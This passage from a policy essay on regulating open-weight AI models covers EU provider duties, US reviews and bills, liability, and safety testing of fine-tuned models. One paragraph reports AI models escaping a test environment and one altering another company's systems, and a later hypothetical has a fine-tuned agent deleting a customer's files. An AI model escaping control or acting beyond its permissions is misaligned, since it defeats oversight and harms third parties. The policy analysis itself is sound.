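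If a developer outside the EU clearly bars people from using or distributing its model in the EU, and a company nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including those that cover training it didn't carry out and may know little about.

Enforcing a licence against modifiers is difficult. The developer has to find out who broke it and in which country they live. It may then have to show that the licence binds them. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, which a training program produces without a human choosing each number. Licences can also rely on contract law, but someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to a contract. If the developer wins, the court can award damages or order the modifier to stop distributing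 the model.

The developer may also have little reason to sue. If a criminal uses a modified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners suffer the loss, and they generally can't enforce a licence between the developer and the criminal. A lawsuit would cost the developer money and draw attention to what its model can do. A developer can't tighten the terms for copies it has already released under the widely used Apache licence, because that licence's copyright permissions are irrevocable. Licence terms therefore work best on established companies, which have lawyers, assets and a reputation to lose.

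### The federal review in the US

The US government has mainly relied on reviews before release. Mollenkamp reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open-weight models, which implies that they are not currently covered.

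The article cites incidents with both open-weight and hosted models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's site. Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 got out through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta now plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If publishing the weights exempted a model from review, Meta would face less scrutiny for version 1.2, which it could not withdraw, than for version 1.1, which it could.

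Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't revoke access or update safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also reports an objection from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, because safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic do stand to gain from such rules, but Amodei's factual claim doesn't depend on his motives, and companies that favour open models accept much of it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models.

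### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December.

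Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies. A developer could release a model that had met the government's standards without a licence, unless the Commerce Secretary blocked the release because it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues attribute a full licensing regime to a different bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under either bill, the government would have to make its decision before anyone downloads the weights. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so many more open models could appear first.

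The third bill, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had tested a model only as a hosted service would therefore have to reconsider the risks before publishing the weights. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text deals with open release more explicitly.

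The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model might therefore count as a frontier developer even if it added little computation. Most modifiers would still be exempt from the main duties, which apply only to developers that have revenues above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

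The text also affects the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not claim the exclusion by pointing to an open model that gives the same answers. This would partly address the problem of many small additions to risk. However, another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which would leave developers some room to argue.

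State laws may matter sooner than any of these bills. Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume a single company controls distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In California, open-source developers pointed out where this assumption didn't fit and persuaded lawmakers to change the bills. Earlier federal drafts would have limited the states' role. Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a September proposal that would have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies.

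### A safe harbour in return for open models

Some proposals would encourage open release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, says that developers who want a downloadable model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, partly because American companies release open models irregularly. Leading American companies want Congress to let them cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

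The think tank suggests requiring companies that accept this antitrust protection, or safe harbour, to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The safe harbour would protect cooperation between companies, but it would not protect them against claims for damage that a modified model causes.

A predictable schedule would help businesses that build on open models, but it could put pressure on the evaluators. Z.ai faced this problem when it announced an approximate release date for GLM-5.3 before completing its review. The proposal would need evaluators who can delay a release without the company losing its antitrust protection. The evaluators would also have to fine-tune each model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

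### Who pays for the damage

Duties to document or test a model don't settle who compensates the victims. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability, and the EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive it had planned. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, October 2026) discusses the gaps this leaves and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. A more general law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, covers software. Under this directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. But the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

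In the US, victims rely mainly on state law. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have left product liability to the states, despite a three-year suspension of state rules on releasing frontier models. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan later proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

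The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is narrower than liability for everything a fine-tuned version does. The rule would cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems when nobody asked it to. If a criminal trains a model to write ransomware, the rule would not cover the resulting attack, because the criminal intended it.

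Responsibility for accidental damage from fine-tuning is harder to assign. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its own harmless documents, unknowingly weakens the model's safety training, and then uses it as an agent that deletes a customer's files. The company could have tested the agent before using it, and the original developer could have warned users that even harmless fine-tuning might weaken the model's safety training. A court could reasonably divide the loss between them, but under a rule about a developer's own models, it is unclear whether the modified version still counts as one.

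Making only the modifier liable may be a weak deterrent, though it seems fair because the modifier made the last change. A penalty deters people only as far as they expect to pay it. If a modifier sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of being identified, a €100,000 penalty deters them only as much as a certain charge of €100. And a private individual can't pay for a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, even if the victims win in court.

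### What each rule encourages

| Rule or proposal | Effect on developers | Effect on modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Reason to test small modifications before release | Little, since almost nobody reaches a third |
| EU open-source exemptions | Reason to avoid restrictive licences | Reason to publish openly, if they count as providers |
| Leaving open weights out of the US review | Reason to publish a model that might fail the review | None |
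| Blocking power or licensing | Reason to satisfy the government before release | Fewer dangerous models to start from |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Reason to publish regularly | Can plan around future releases |
| Liability for developers alone | Reason to test more, or to stop publishing | Little reason to take care |
| Liability for modifiers alone | Little reason to test modified versions | Reason for companies to test, but not for anonymous users |

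Full liability for every modified version would push developers towards hosted models, since they can't supervise strangers or insure against an unlimited number of them. That would reduce misuse of new models, but it would also deprive researchers and small companies of models they can run themselves. With no liability at all, a developer that does worst-case fine-tuning spends more and releases later than a competitor that skips it.

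A compromise would make developers liable if they failed to test for modifications they could foresee, or hid what the tests found. Foreseeable modifications include malicious fine-tuning on a small budget, harmless fine-tuning, and deleting the refusal pattern. This rule would reward developers for work they can do while they still control the weights. But a company could run weak tests and claim to have done its duty, so a regulator would have to set minimum standards for the attacks used in testing.

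Requiring companies that supply modified models to repeat basic safety tests would be more useful than a compute threshold, and it need not be a large burden. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens, then tests it on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, with answers of 500 tokens each. Producing the answers takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the number used for fine-tuning.
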